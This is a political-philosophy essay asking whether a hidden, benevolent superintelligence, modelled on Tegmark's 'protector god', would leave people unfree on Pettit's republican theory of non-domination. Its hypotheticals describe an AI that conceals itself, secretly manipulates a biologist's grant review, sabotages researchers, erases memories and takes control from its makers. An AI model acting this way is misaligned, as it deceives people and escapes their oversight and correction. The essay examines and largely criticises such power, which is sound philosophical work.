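# Would a hidden, benevolent superintelligence leave people unfree? The republican objection

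## What is a concealed benevolent guardian, and what is the republican objection to it?

In political philosophy, republicanism is a tradition of thinking about freedom that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to any modern party. Its central idea is that a free person has no master. On this view, someone who lives at another's mercy is unfree, even if the other is kind and mostly leaves them alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry, the philosopher Philip Pettit has done more than anyone else to develop this idea into a contemporary theory.

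Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applied that theory to artificial intelligence. He argued that people would be unfree under a friendly superintelligence, however well it treated them. Superintelligence here means, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Sparrow did not discuss a machine that hides. A superintelligence that protected people secretly and well is a harder case for republicans, because the people under it would not know there was anything to complain about.

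### The guardian and where the picture comes from

Four assumptions define the concealed guardian. It can alter almost any human choice, and no human institution can shut it out. It means well and understands people's interests. Nobody knows that it exists. It alone judges what people would consent to, and it acts on that judgment without asking them.

The assumption that the guardian means well is a large concession. Much writing about superintelligence is about how to make sure that such a machine would care about human beings at all. Here that problem is treated as solved, which leaves the question of power. A guardian that must stay hidden has to rely on its own judgement, because it cannot ask anyone's permission. At most it can go by hypothetical consent, which is consent that people have not given but would give under stated conditions, such as full information. Whoever states the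 conditions has a good deal of influence over the answer, and under these assumptions the guardian states them too.

Tegmark (2017) had already described such a guardian in *Life 3.0*, a physicist's survey of possible futures with AI. His "protector god" is a nearly omniscient and omnipotent machine that makes people happier only in ways that let them feel in control of their own destiny. It monitors all human activity and makes many nudges too small to notice. Had it existed in the 1930s, Tegmark suggests, it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. It could avert an accidental nuclear war in a way that people would attribute to luck, or give people ideas for useful inventions while they sleep. Tegmark thinks it could start as an AI that people know about. Its makers would cede control to it, and it would later go into hiding and erase people's knowledge of it.

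Tegmark also lists drawbacks. The protector god has to let some preventable suffering happen, because a world without any would reveal its existence. He compares it to the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, who knew in advance about German submarine attacks but acted on only a fraction of what they knew, to protect their secret. The machine may also hold back human technology to stay far enough ahead to escape detection, and some religious people may dislike a machine that tries to outdo their god. The list doesn't include the complaint that people have acquired a master. Tegmark does mention freedom when explaining why the machine tolerates some suffering, saying that "perceived freedom" makes people happier overall. A republican would object that people can perceive themselves as free while they have a master.

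*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary of Tegmark's futures written for the Future of Life Institute, which he helped to found, lists the protector god alongside a "benevolent dictator", an AI that everybody knows is running society and that most people approve of. In Tegmark's book, some of the dictator's subjects wish for more freedom to shape their society but keep quiet because a challenge would be suicidal. People under the protector god have far less reason to wish for that freedom, since they mostly suppose they already have it. They know less than the dictator's subjects, but they seem to be just as much in the machine's power.

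The concealed guardian goes further than Tegmark's machine in two ways. Tegmark's protector god hides well enough that "many humans even doubt" that it exists, whereas nobody at all knows of the concealed guardian. It also aims at happiness, with no test of what people would agree to, while the concealed guardian holds back from whatever people would refuse if they understood. This appeal to consent helps the guardian's defenders, because it makes the guardian look much more respectful than a machine that simply maximizes people's happiness.

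### A biologist and her neighbour

In an invented case, a biologist applies for a grant to study how a certain virus changes hosts. The guardian foresees that the work would lead, some years later, to a pathogen that nobody could contain, and it predicts that she would agree to drop the project if she knew this. So it secretly arranges for a reviewer who would have been enthusiastic to come across a discouraging paper the night before the panel meets, and the application's score falls just short. The biologist blames the panel, sulks for a week and starts on something else.

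Her neighbour is a schoolteacher whom the guardian has never interfered with in any way. He has changed jobs, moved house, and joined and left a choir. The guardian could have stopped any of this but never saw a reason to.

According to the republican objection, both the biologist and the neighbour are unfree. Many people would accept this about the biologist, at least as regards her grant. *Life 3.0* describes a similar case, a "gatekeeper" AI that exists only to prevent a rival superintelligence. It sabotages researchers so discreetly that they may never notice, if necessary by erasing their memory of their progress. It is harder to persuade people that the neighbour is unfree, and the republican definitions are needed to explain why he is.

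### Interference and domination

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, begins with a single choice among options X, Y and Z. Another agent interferes in the choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these. Replacing an option usually means attaching a penalty to it. Speaking one's mind and then losing one's job is a different option from simply speaking one's mind, even if one says the same words. Misrepresentation includes manipulation as well as lies.

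By this definition, the guardian interfered with the biologist in two ways. It removed the option of doing the research with that grant, and it misled her about her options, since she applied believing that a panel of her peers would decide. Threats are the only form of interference that a concealed guardian cannot use in its own name, because a threat is credible only to someone who has heard of whoever is making it.

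If no guardian existed and the reviewer had found the discouraging paper by chance, the biologist would have received the same letter and drawn the same conclusions from it. But *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) holds that only another agent's control makes a choice properly unfree. Accidents and natural obstacles can take away someone's capacity to choose, which is a loss, but they do not subject the person to anyone's will. So two biologists could have the same experience though only one of them suffered interference, and neither could tell whether she was the one.

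Domination is a matter of what an agent can do, whether or not it ever does it. Pettit's formulation of 1997, which Sparrow quotes, has three conditions. One agent dominates another to the extent that

- it has the capacity to interfere,
- its power to do so is arbitrary,
- and the power extends to some of the choices that would otherwise be up to the other.

Republicans use "arbitrary" as a technical term for power that is unchecked by those subject to it, though they disagree about what would count as a sufficient check. An agent can hold arbitrary power without using it capriciously or badly. Pettit warns that readers who miss this tend to mistake the republican definition of freedom for a disguised moral judgement.

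Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about the government. At election time the employer happens to be indulgent, and the employee says what she likes. Pettit says she enjoys latitude without liberty, because she speaks only with the employer's permission. Freedom as non-domination requires that nobody have that kind of power over her.

The rival ideal is freedom as non-interference, which Pettit associates with Isaiah Berlin. Berlin compared the options in a choice to doors, and thought a person was free to the extent that other people had not shut any of them, including doors the person did not want to go through. Republicans also require that there be no doorkeeper, someone who can shut a door at their own discretion. If there is a doorkeeper, the person goes through a door only because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit calls this standby control.

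The two accounts of freedom disagree about the neighbour. The guardian has blocked none of his choices, so if freedom is non-interference, he is free as far as the guardian is concerned, while the biologist is unfree in the matter of her grant. If freedom is non-domination, he is as unfree as she is, because the guardian could block any of his choices and has the same power over both of them.

Thomas Hobbes had a less demanding notion of freedom than either, as Pettit reads him. He held that a choice is unfree only when something prevents a person from taking the option they actually prefer. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. The objection is stronger here because a guardian that can alter almost any choice could presumably alter preferences too. On Hobbes's view, it could free the biologist by making her lose interest in viruses.

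Domination also comes in degrees. Pettit says it varies with whether the power rests on a passing opportunity or a lasting asymmetry, which modes of interference are available, and how difficult or dangerous it is to interfere. A mugger has power for a few minutes and risks jail. The concealed guardian has power permanently, in nearly every mode, and at no apparent risk, so its domination is close to the maximum on these dimensions. But Pettit also allows that an agent's ability to interfere may vary with how congenial it finds intrusion, and a benevolent guardian would presumably find harmful intrusion very uncongenial. A defender of the guardian could try to argue from this that it dominates people less.

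### The objection as an argument

With the definitions in place, the objection is short.

1. A person is unfree in a choice if another agent can interfere in it at will.
2. The guardian can interfere at will in almost any choice that people make.
3. The guardian's kindness, its reliability and its estimate of what people would consent to are not checks that people hold.
4. So people are unfree under the guardian.

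Anyone who sides with Berlin will reject Premise 1, the republican conception of freedom. Pettit himself allows that their conception, freedom as non-interference, satisfies the ordinary assumptions about what freedom is. He argues that non-domination is a more demanding ideal and better explains why people care about freedom when they judge their institutions. The disagreement is therefore about which ideal is worth having, and the doorkeeper example is meant to favor non-domination. If being allowed through a door by someone who could have shut it seems as good as there being no such person, the argument has no basis.

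Premise 2 comes straight from the description of the guardian. Premise 3 is needed because someone could accept that description and still doubt that a being so kind, dependable and scrupulous about consent can act "at will". A check, in the sense that matters to republicans, is something that the people subject to a power can use against it, as citizens can use a court or an election. Kindness and reliability describe the guardian's own character and behaviour, and it estimates people's consent by its own reasoning, in which they take no part, so none of these gives them a check on it. If the guardian is mistaken about the biologist, and she would in fact have insisted on going ahead under strict containment, she cannot correct the mistake or appeal against the decision, because she does not know that anyone made one.

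Of the three, the estimate of consent seems the best candidate for a check, because it at least refers to what the biologist would want. Pettit assumes that a hindrance reduces a person's freedom even if she welcomes it, but that something subject to her own will is not a hindrance at all. Whether the guardian interfered with the biologist therefore depends on what a correct prediction of her agreement amounts to. If it shows only that she would welcome the loss of her grant, the guardian has still interfered with her. If it really puts the decision under her will, perhaps it has not. Berlin, who was not a republican, was suspicious of the second reading. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he accepts that someone may coerce him for a good that he is too blind to see, and that this may even benefit him, but he resists the further claim that "then I am not being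 coerced, for I have willed it". By that standard, the guardian coerced the biologist even if it did her a great service.

Step 4 requires one more move, from unfree choices to unfree people. It would be odd to call someone unfree because a colleague could hide their favourite mug at will. Pettit counts a person as dominated only in cases that involve the basic liberties, the choices that matter for a flourishing life in a given society and that all its members can enjoy together. His examples include managing one's own affairs, associating with others, entering into contracts and moving house. This restriction doesn't help the guardian's defenders, because a being that can alter almost any choice can interfere with all of these. The neighbour's job change and house move are among these liberties, even though the guardian interfered with neither.

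Calling people "unfree" in step 4 leaves open whether the guardian's rule is good overall. Pettit accepts that non-domination is not the only value people may care about in ethics or politics, and the loss of the biologist's grant may have saved a great many lives.

The definitions behind premise 1 are Pettit's. Sparrow's published case for premises 2 and 3 concerns a superintelligence whose presence people feel every day. He expects them to pander to it, as cats and dogs work to please their owners, and perhaps to live in fear that their luck will run out. People would do neither under a concealed guardian, because they would not know it existed. Applying the argument to a hidden guardian is therefore an inference from republican theory, based on the fact that Pettit's three conditions concern what an agent is able to do, regardless of what its subjects know.

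## Why do republicans say that the servant of a kind master is unfree?

Premise 1 of the objection, that another agent's power to interfere at will makes a person unfree, comes from the Roman law of slavery. In *A Third Concept of Liberty*, the historian Quentin Skinner (2002) traced it to the Digest, a compilation of Roman legal writings. The Digest divides everyone into free persons and slaves, and defines slavery as subjection to someone else's dominion, contrary to nature. A free person is *sui iuris*, able to act in their own right, while a slave is in a master's power. This definition doesn't depend on how the master behaves, so a slave with a kind master is as much a slave as one with a cruel master.

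The Romans called a free person *liber*, a slave *servus*, and the slave's relationship to the master, or *dominus*, *dominatio*. In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, Pettit described a slave whose master is gentle and gullible, so the slave can outwit him and do as he likes in almost everything. Pettit said the Romans did not think this slave was free, because he could do these things only as long as his master allowed it.

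English critics of the crown took up the idea in the early seventeenth century. Charles I claimed a prerogative to imprison people without trial and impose levies without Parliament's consent in times of necessity. His critics objected to his using this power but, according to Skinner, objected more deeply to his having it at all. If the king could take away anyone's property or liberty at his discretion, people held these things "of grace", as favours rather than rights. In 1640 the pamphleteer Henry Parker attacked Ship Money, a naval levy that Charles had extended to the whole country. If people could do no better than "presume well of our Princes", he asked, "wherein doe we differ in condition from the most abject of all bondslaves?" This objection applies even if the prince is good.

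Pettit (2009), in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, a handout for a lecture in Cambridge, borrows two phrases from Richard Price, an eighteenth-century minister who supported the American colonists. Price worried about people whose ability to choose depends on another's "indulgence" or "accidental mildness". The mildness may be real, but it is accidental in the sense that the people who benefit from it cannot hold the master to it. The colonists had an example of this in the 1760s, when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, which had taxed them, but declared at the same time that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. In the interview with Mounk, Pettit says Parliament was proving to be a kindly boss while insisting that it was still the boss.

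Many of these writers were well-off men comparing themselves to slaves, and they may have exaggerated. Charles had also thrown people in prison, so his subjects had ordinary reasons to fear him. To separate the power from its use, Pettit turns to Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Nineteenth-century law gives Torvald, a banker, enormous power over what his wife Nora may do, but he dotes on her and denies her nothing a banker's wife could ordinarily expect. If being free means being left alone, Nora seems to be free. Pettit expects his readers to disagree because, in the magazine Prospect's summary of the example, she lives under Torvald's thumb.

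Not everybody has this reaction to Nora, and those who don't need an argument.

### Two doors and a doorkeeper

Pettit starts from a premise that Berlin already accepted. Suppose a servant can go through door A or door B, and her master holds the keys to both.

First, the master locks door B. Hobbes would say that the servant is still free unless she wants to use it. He reasoned this way when Bishop Bramhall challenged him with the case of a man who is deciding whether to play tennis when, unknown to him, somebody has shut the door of the court. Hobbes answered that the shut door does not impede the man until he has a will to play.

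Suppose someone wants to go through door B, but it is locked and only door A is open. If freedom required only that the door she wants be open, she could liberate herself by ceasing to want B, just as a prisoner could by learning to like prison. But B would still be locked, so Berlin requires both doors to be open. Pettit calls this the self-adaptation argument.

Now the master unlocks both doors, but only because the servant has spent months laughing at his jokes. Before that, he disliked her and would have shut door B. If freedom requires only open doors, she has made herself free by fawning on him. Pettit finds this as absurd as the idea that the prisoner could free himself by coming to like his cell. From this self-ingratiation argument, he concludes that freedom also requires that there be no doorkeeper.

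| Case | Freedom as non-frustration (Hobbes) | Freedom as non-interference (Berlin) | Freedom as non-domination (republicans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The master has locked B, and she wants B | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| The master has locked B, and she has taught herself to want only A | Free | Unfree | Unfree |
| Both doors are open because she has charmed the master, who keeps the keys | Free | Free | Unfree |
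| Both doors are open and nobody holds the keys | Free | Free | Free |

Pettit also puts the disagreement in terms of probabilities. Berlin requires the chance of interference to be low whichever door the servant chooses. Republicans require it to be low for every door both while the master is friendly and if he turns hostile. Charming him keeps him friendly but doesn't limit what he could do if he turned hostile. The republican requirement is therefore stricter than that of some of Pettit's critics, who think it is enough for interference to be improbable.

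One objection to this argument is that the prisoner and the servant are not quite alike. The servant's charm really does open her door, while the prisoner's door stays locked. People do sometimes free themselves by charm, as when a prisoner talks a guard into letting him escape. A republican can answer that the escaped prisoner is out of the guard's reach, while the servant's master can still lock door B tomorrow. If she had charmed him into handing over the keys, she would be free, and there would be nothing absurd about that. This answer seems right, but it assumes that an open door is not enough for freedom if someone may shut it tomorrow, which is the point in dispute.

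The argument works better against Berlin himself, because he also said that a free person has an area of life in which "one is one's own master" and need not account to anyone. The servant has no such area if she has to keep the master's favor to keep her options open. A defender of non-interference who doesn't think freedom requires such an area can accept the table and deny that the third row is a problem.

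### From free choices to free persons

The argument so far concerns a single choice, but Roman writers cared mainly about who counted as a free person. Pettit defines a free person by status. To have that status, a person must enjoy the same adequate range of undominated choices as everyone else, with the same adequate safeguards. He does not define it by the number of undominated choices a person has, partly because domination varies in so many ways that nobody could add up the choices. Counting would also make some people freer than others, whereas the tradition held that free persons are equally free. Pettit quotes Cicero's line that liberty that "isn't equal throughout" is not liberty at all.

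The basic liberties make up the range of choices. All members of a society must be able to enjoy them together, which requires two things. Everyone must be able to exercise them at the same time, which rules out driving on whichever side of the road one likes. They must also remain worth having when many people exercise them, which rules out speaking to an assembly whenever one wishes, since nobody would enjoy it if everybody else were talking too. The law can often make an unworkable choice workable through traffic rules or rules of debate. Pettit leaves the details to each society. He counts only the most general choices, because someone free to say what they think doesn't need a separate liberty for each opinion.

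Pettit uses the eyeball test to judge whether safeguards are sufficient. People have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without the other person's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. The test allows a lot of inequality. One citizen can travel by private plane and another by bus, provided the first has no hold over the second. It also allows some unused power, since the prospect of disgrace may be enough to restrain a rich neighbour where the law doesn't.

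The test concerns good reasons, so people's feelings do not decide the result. A timid person may lower her eyes before someone who has no power over her, and a defiant servant may stare down a master who could ruin him. Nora fails the test however cheerful she is, because the law would not protect her if Torvald's mood changed. In the interview with Mounk, Pettit recalls his shock at the power he had over students when he began teaching in America. He told them that if they felt he had treated them unfairly, an independent examiner would look at the case. Presumably he graded fairly anyway, but he didn't want his students to have to depend on that. By his own standard, a rule would have been better, since a professor can break a promise.

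The eyeball test is harder to apply to a concealed guardian. The biologist who lost her grant and the schoolteacher next door can look each other in the eye, but neither can look at the guardian. The test is meant for relations between people, and Pettit treats their relation to the state as a separate question. One could still ask whether they have good reason to fear the guardian or defer to it. Its power to end the biologist's career seems a good reason to fear it, but only if its goodwill might fail. Deference would gain her nothing, because the guardian already acts on her interests and on what it thinks she would agree to. The basic liberties give republicans a firmer complaint, because a free person has safeguards when exercising them, such as when changing jobs or joining a choir, and nobody has safeguards against the guardian.

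### Is there such a thing as a master who never interferes?

Goldwater (2020) argues in *Freedom and Actual Interference* (*Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*) that Berlin's theory can explain what is wrong with slavery without appealing to republican theory. A prisoner who sits still is unfree for his whole sentence, although he never touches the walls. In the same way, people are unfree to do what the law forbids even if the police never come for them. Goldwater concludes that walls and laws interfere all the time because they close off choices, whether or not anyone tries to make those choices.

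If Goldwater is right, there has never been a slave whose master did not interfere. Suppose the slave wants to denounce slavery, keep his children from the auction block, or leave. If the master lets him leave for good, he is no longer a slave, and if the master refuses, he interferes. The only slave who never faces interference is one who wants nothing his master would refuse, and Pettit's lucky slave is then like the prisoner who has learned to like prison. Goldwater adds that the law of slavery interferes with the slave whatever his master is like. The master's permission doesn't remove that interference, just as a Mafia boss's go-ahead doesn't make someone free to commit murder.

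Goldwater says much the same about Nora. Torvald denies her nothing within the "accepted parameters" of a banker's wife's life, but Goldwater regards those parameters as the interference. Under coverture, the legal doctrine that gave a husband broad authority over his wife, she might be unable to own property or get a divorce, however much Torvald doted on her.

This criticism of the examples is convincing, since slavery and coverture both took away many options. The best republican answer is to consider a case without laws or walls, where only someone's will could stop a person. Goldwater himself imagines a prisoner surrounded by guards. He says that if the guards choose to let the prisoner go, he is just as free as he would be in a cell that happens not to be escape-proof. But guards can close ranks whenever they like, whereas a gap in a wall stays open until someone repairs it. While the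 prisoner is still within the guards' reach, his freedom to leave depends on their continuing to allow it.

Goldwater considers cases of domination outside the law, such as an employee who cannot refuse her boss's requests. He thinks it is controversial whether she is unfree. If she is, he suggests, then whatever makes up the enduring domination can count as enduring interference. A republican can accept this. The two sides would then agree that she is unfree and disagree mainly about whether to call an unused power interference.

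The guardian is a purer case of the kind master than any slaveholder, because no law or wall holds the schoolteacher back. He has changed jobs and moved house without the guardian putting any obstacle in his way. But Goldwater's question about the slave who wants to leave applies here too, since the schoolteacher might rather live without a guardian. By hiding, the guardian has kept him from considering the matter or raising it with anyone. Pettit counts concealing a door, like locking or jamming it, as a form of interference that Berlin would recognize, so the schoolteacher may be unfree in one respect even on Berlin's view. The guardian's defenders could reply that nobody can shut it out, so there was no door to conceal. But the schoolteacher might at least have asked it to leave, and a guardian that cares about consent would have had some reason to listen.

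### When nobody has heard of the master

Apart from that one hidden option, people under the guardian seem to be in the position of the charming servant in the table's third row. Their options are open, but someone else has the power to close them. Unlike the servant, they did not gain these options by charm, because they cannot flatter a guardian they have never heard of. The absurd result that Pettit used against Berlin, that people could make themselves free by fawning, therefore cannot arise.

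A follower of Berlin could take advantage of this by amending the theory to say that people are free only if the doors are open, and not open because they courted the doorkeeper. This gives the republican verdict on the charming servant and still counts the schoolteacher as free to change jobs. To resist it, republicans have to rely on a separate argument in Pettit's lecture, about dependence on another's will. However friendly the doorkeeper is, nothing stops it from acting otherwise if it changes. It may not care which door people use, but they remain subject to the will it would form if its goodwill failed. Pettit says this is so even if the doorkeeper never wanted the power. His argument does not involve flattery or require that anybody know about the doorkeeper.

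Comparing two servants in the same house may help to show that flattery is not the main problem. One has spent a year winning the master over. The other has had her own way since she arrived because, unknown to her, she reminds him of his late sister. The flatterer has probably had the more humiliating year. But the master has the same keys and the same discretion over both, and it would be odd if the second servant were free merely because she won his favor without trying.

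Someone may still think that having a master is bad because of the fear, the fawning and the habit of watching one's words. That person will find little wrong with the second servant's life and less with life under a concealed guardian. They have some republican support, since the parliamentarians in Skinner's account complained of *knowing* that they lived at the king's discretion, and Skinner adds in a footnote that dependence restricts liberty only when people are aware of it. Pettit disagrees, holding that domination, unlike subordination (the philosopher Niko Kolodny's rival complaint), doesn't require people to be aware of the relationship. Bramhall's tennis player partly supports Pettit. Anyone who thinks the man was unfree to play accepts that people can lose freedom without noticing, but in his case somebody had actually shut the door.

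## What makes power arbitrary, and does serving people's interests cure it?

The guardian's defenders can accept that the servant of a kind master is unfree and still deny that people under the guardian have a master. Domination is subjection to arbitrary power, and the defenders may argue that the guardian's power isn't arbitrary because the guardian uses it only to serve the interests of the people subject to it. The biologist whose grant it stopped, for example, has as strong an interest as anyone in avoiding the pathogen that her research would have led to.

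Sparrow considered this reply for a superintelligence that people know about, and answered that a benevolent dictator who interferes only in people's interests "is still a dictator". Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, criticizes Sparrow's overall argument but doesn't rely on this reply. Luck compares a friendly superintelligence with God and finds that even perfect goodness and a superior grasp of human interests don't seem to prevent domination if people can't control the interference. Luck instead doubts whether such a loss of freedom would be bad.

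But both treat control as the test of whether power is arbitrary. Republicans disagree about that test, and one of their accounts makes people's interests central.

### Tracking interests and being forced to track them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that republicans cannot mean "random" by "arbitrary", because a slave who has learned to predict his master's behaviour is no freer for it. They also cannot mean that all discretion is arbitrary. Congress gives the Federal Reserve discretion in pursuing certain policy goals, and this doesn't seem to make Americans less free, provided the bank has to justify its conduct against a shared understanding of its goals and permitted methods.

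In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit held that power is arbitrary unless something forces it to track the interests and ideas of the people it affects. Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger of oligarchy* (2014) quotes the political version, under which a state counts as a republic only if it is "forced to track the common interests of its citizens". These must be interests that citizens could recognize and avow as their own. A ruler who forces people to be pious for the sake of their souls fails this condition if they would disown the interest he claims to serve. The guardian comes much closer to meeting it, since the biologist would readily avow an interest in not starting a pandemic.

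But the guardian also has to be *forced* to serve that interest. Suppose two landlords charge the same fair rent. One is fair-minded, while the other would like to charge more but knows a tribunal would make him refund the difference. Both serve their tenants' interest in not being overcharged, but only the second is forced to. If the fair-minded landlord runs up gambling debts and changes his attitude, his tenants have no protection.

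The guardian is like the fair-minded landlord. It probably follows people's interests more closely than any tribunal could force it to, but nothing would restrain it if it stopped caring about them. On Pettit's early account, its power is therefore arbitrary even if it has never made a bad decision.

A defender might say that the guardian's goodwill is itself a force, because it makes the guardian serve people's interests. But then every kind master is forced to be kind, and the word "forced" adds nothing. It would also follow that the slave of a sufficiently kind master is free, which is what republicans set out to deny. There is an old literature of advice to rulers, known as "mirrors for princes", that aimed to make the master a better person. The republican aim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, is to make him less of a master. (A guardian that could not possibly lose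 its goodwill would be a harder case.)

### The key to the alcohol cupboard

Pettit later emphasized control. In a passage from *On the People's Terms* (2012) that Luck quotes, he describes dominating interference as "uncontrolled by the person on the receiving end". He illustrates interference that the person does control with a case about drinking.

Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it on less than twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. That evening she pleads and he refuses, though she can have it the next evening if she still wants it. Bob has blocked something she wants to do, but his power over her isn't arbitrary, because he is carrying out her instructions and has to answer to her for how he does it.

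Suppose Bob notices how much Andrea drinks and takes the key without asking. He refuses her on the same evening for the same reason, and her health benefits just as much. This time he dominates her, because she did not set the terms and cannot change them. Pettit calls such conduct paternalistic when someone imposes his own interpretation of another person's interests and discounts hers as inferior. Pettit writes that the paternalist interferes "according to my own arbitrium, or ‘will’, not yours". "Arbitrary" comes from the Latin *arbitrium*, and a decision can follow another person's *arbitrium* and still be wise.

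The guardian treated the biologist as Bob treats Andrea when he takes the key without being asked. She never gave it any authority over her grants, and she cannot end its control by giving notice. A defender could say that she would have given it that authority if she had understood the danger, but that argument relies on hypothetical consent rather than on her interests.

Pettit extends the idea of control to the state. A tax collector interferes with people who would rather keep their money, but Pettit holds that this doesn't dominate them insofar as they share equally in controlling those in power. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, he compares three ways of basing a state's legitimacy on the will of its citizens and argues that only the one based on control ensures that individuals are not dominated.

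In *What is arbitrary power?*, Arnold and Harris (2017) call this emphasis on control a mistake and say Pettit "got it right the first time". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he never changed his mind, but came to prefer "uncontrolled" to "arbitrary" because it is clearer. Either way, the two formulations can give different results, because something other than the people affected could force a power to track their interests.

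One of Arnold and Harris's criticisms is that, in the cupboard example, Andrea's control seems to depend on Bob's attitude after all. Bob returns the key because he values his relationship with her. If he were indifferent to her, her instructions might achieve nothing. They make the same point about a government that listens to its citizens because it fears a revolt. If it decided that they were too timid to revolt, it could stop listening.

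This shows that the cupboard is a poor example of secure control, but it may not show that control is the wrong test. Andrea could call a locksmith, or ask a court to make Bob return her property, and these remedies would make her control less dependent on Bob's affection. Luck takes a stricter formula from Arnold and Harris that would deal with the problem. Under it, B's power over A is arbitrary unless it is reliably constrained by "effective rules, procedures, etc., that give A control over B's exercise of that ...". The formula matches the control account, which Arnold and Harris set out and then reject, though it is easy to mistake for their own view.

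Their other criticisms are more troubling for that account. If having a vote were enough to prevent domination, a state that gave everyone a vote could enact dominating laws and still pass the test. They also discuss whether someone should prefer living at home, where she has a say in the laws, to living in Sweden, where she would have none. In Sweden, she would seem to depend on the politicians' generosity. Arnold and Harris reply that if Swedish laws effectively protect her interests, they will also forbid officials to interfere with her arbitrarily, so she needn't rely on anyone's generosity.

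This is the best argument for letting interests decide the matter, but it doesn't support the case for a concealed guardian. Swedish laws protect the newcomer because they bind the officials. No law binds the guardian, so the biologist has to rely on its generosity, which the newcomer doesn't have to do with the officials.

The choice between the accounts would matter more for a different guardian. Suppose that an independent device stopped the guardian whenever it was about to act against people's interests, and that people had no more influence over the device than over the guardian. The device would force the guardian to track their interests, so the guardian might no longer hold arbitrary power by Arnold and Harris's standard, though it still would by the control standard. Arnold and Harris cite the political theorist Patchen Markell's argument that Pettit's emphasis on control confuses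 domination with usurpation, a different injustice that has more to do with control. The biologist's remaining complaint against the supervised guardian may be about usurpation, because the guardian would have made a decision that belonged to the panel, even though the device prevented it from deciding badly.

### Rules that everyone knows

In *What counts as arbitrary power?*, Frank Lovett, another leading republican, argues for a procedural account that leaves both interests and control out of the definition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, power is not arbitrary to the extent that "effective rules, procedures, or goals that are common knowledge" reliably constrain it. These constraints have to hold across a wide range of circumstances, so a rule that officials follow only in quiet times wouldn't count. The account is roughly the traditional idea of the rule of law,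 considerably extended.

Lovett's account of arbitrary power can be applied without knowing what is good for anybody, but it also implies that a harmful rule may be enough to prevent domination. Arnold and Harris give the example of a rule to expel minority students. If everyone knows the rule and it reliably binds the school, Lovett has to say that the school's power to expel them isn't arbitrary. Arnold and Harris expect him to answer that the rule is terrible for other reasons, since non-domination is not the only value. They find this answer too weak because republicans usually treat non-domination as the core of justice, which makes it high praise to say that a rule eliminates domination.

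On Lovett's account, whether power is arbitrary doesn't depend on whether it serves people's interests, so serving them is no cure. For a goal to make the guardian's power non-arbitrary, it would have to constrain the guardian from outside and be common knowledge. The guardian could argue that its goal of promoting people's good reliably controls what it does, but that isn't enough if the goal is just something it happens to want. Nor can the goal be common knowledge if nobody knows there is a guardian.

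The table applies these standards to the biologist's grant. It begins with the standard that the guardian's defenders would like to use.

| Standard | What the guardian would need in order to pass | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking interests (the defenders' reply) | It interferes with her grant only when this serves interests that she could avow | Yes, if its predictions are right |
| Forced tracking (Pettit in 1997; Arnold and Harris) | Something besides its own goodwill would stop or correct it if it went against those interests | No |
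| Control (Pettit in 2012) | It acts on terms that she sets, alone or with others, and has to answer for its conduct | No |
| Control through reliable procedures (the formula that Luck uses) | She has a dependable procedure for directing or overturning its decision, such as an appeal | No |
| Known constraints (Lovett) | Effective rules, procedures or goals bind it, and everyone concerned knows about them | No |

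The guardian meets only the first standard, which none of these republicans accepts. It fails the others for different reasons. It could satisfy Lovett by announcing itself and submitting to binding public rules, even if the biologist still had no say. To meet Pettit's later standard, it would have to give people a share in controlling it.

### Harbour's dilemma

Appealing to people's interests also creates a problem within republican theory. Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter, two critics of Pettit, argued that a theory on which only constraints reduce freedom can explain what is bad about domination, because people in someone else's power are more likely to be constrained and this likelihood already makes them less free. Harbour (2012), in *Non-domination and pure negative liberty*, argues that Pettit's response means he must either concede that domination doesn't limit a person's freedom when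 she regards it as consistent with her own best interests, or accept that people can be forced to be free. Pettit explicitly wants to avoid the second commitment.

Pettit held, as Goldwater reports, that laws which track citizens' "avowed interests" don't reduce their freedom. The difficulty is who decides what a person's interests are. If the person's own opinion settles the question, a slave who sincerely believes that his master knows best seems to be free. If a person's interests don't depend on what she thinks, someone could drag her, protesting, towards her own good without making her less free. Berlin distrusted this idea, which lies behind Rousseau's phrase "forced to be free".

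The guardian's defenders could try to use either side of the dilemma if it confessed to the biologist. If she were grateful, they could say that she regarded its interference as good for her and so lost no freedom. If she were furious, they could say that it served her real interests and so left her free anyway. But even if she were grateful afterwards, she had no opinion about the guardian's power when it acted, because she had never heard of it.

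Republicans can answer the dilemma by making freedom depend on control instead of interests. The contented slave is then unfree because he has no control over his master, whatever he thinks of him, and the protesting woman is unfree because she has no control over the person dragging her, however much good it does her. Pettit's later work supports this answer, since he assumes that even a welcome hindrance reduces freedom unless it is subject to the agent's will.

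When Bob refuses Andrea the key against her wishes, it seems more accurate to say that he takes no freedom from her than that he forces her to be free, because she arranged the refusal and can end it with a day's notice. This would explain why she isn't dominated, as Pettit says, even though her case may look like a counterexample. The notice is crucial, because if she had handed over the key for good, it would be much less clear that Bob was still acting under her control.

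The answer is harder to accept in politics, where individuals only share control. A citizen who votes against a tax and loses must pay it anyway, and she may not accept that the state hasn't dominated her. Pettit responds that nobody can resent having to live on equal terms with others and share control. Whether or not that satisfies her, the guardian's defenders cannot use this response, because neither the biologist nor anyone else shares control of the guardian.

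Arnold and Harris want to keep interests in the definition, so they would need a different answer. They can say that the contented slave is dominated because nothing forces his master to serve his interests. The protesting woman is a harder case for them, because if courts reliably forced officials to serve her interests, and those interests really required coercing her, she would seem to count as undominated. They could reply that interests a person cannot avow don't count, though this restores some authority to her own opinion.

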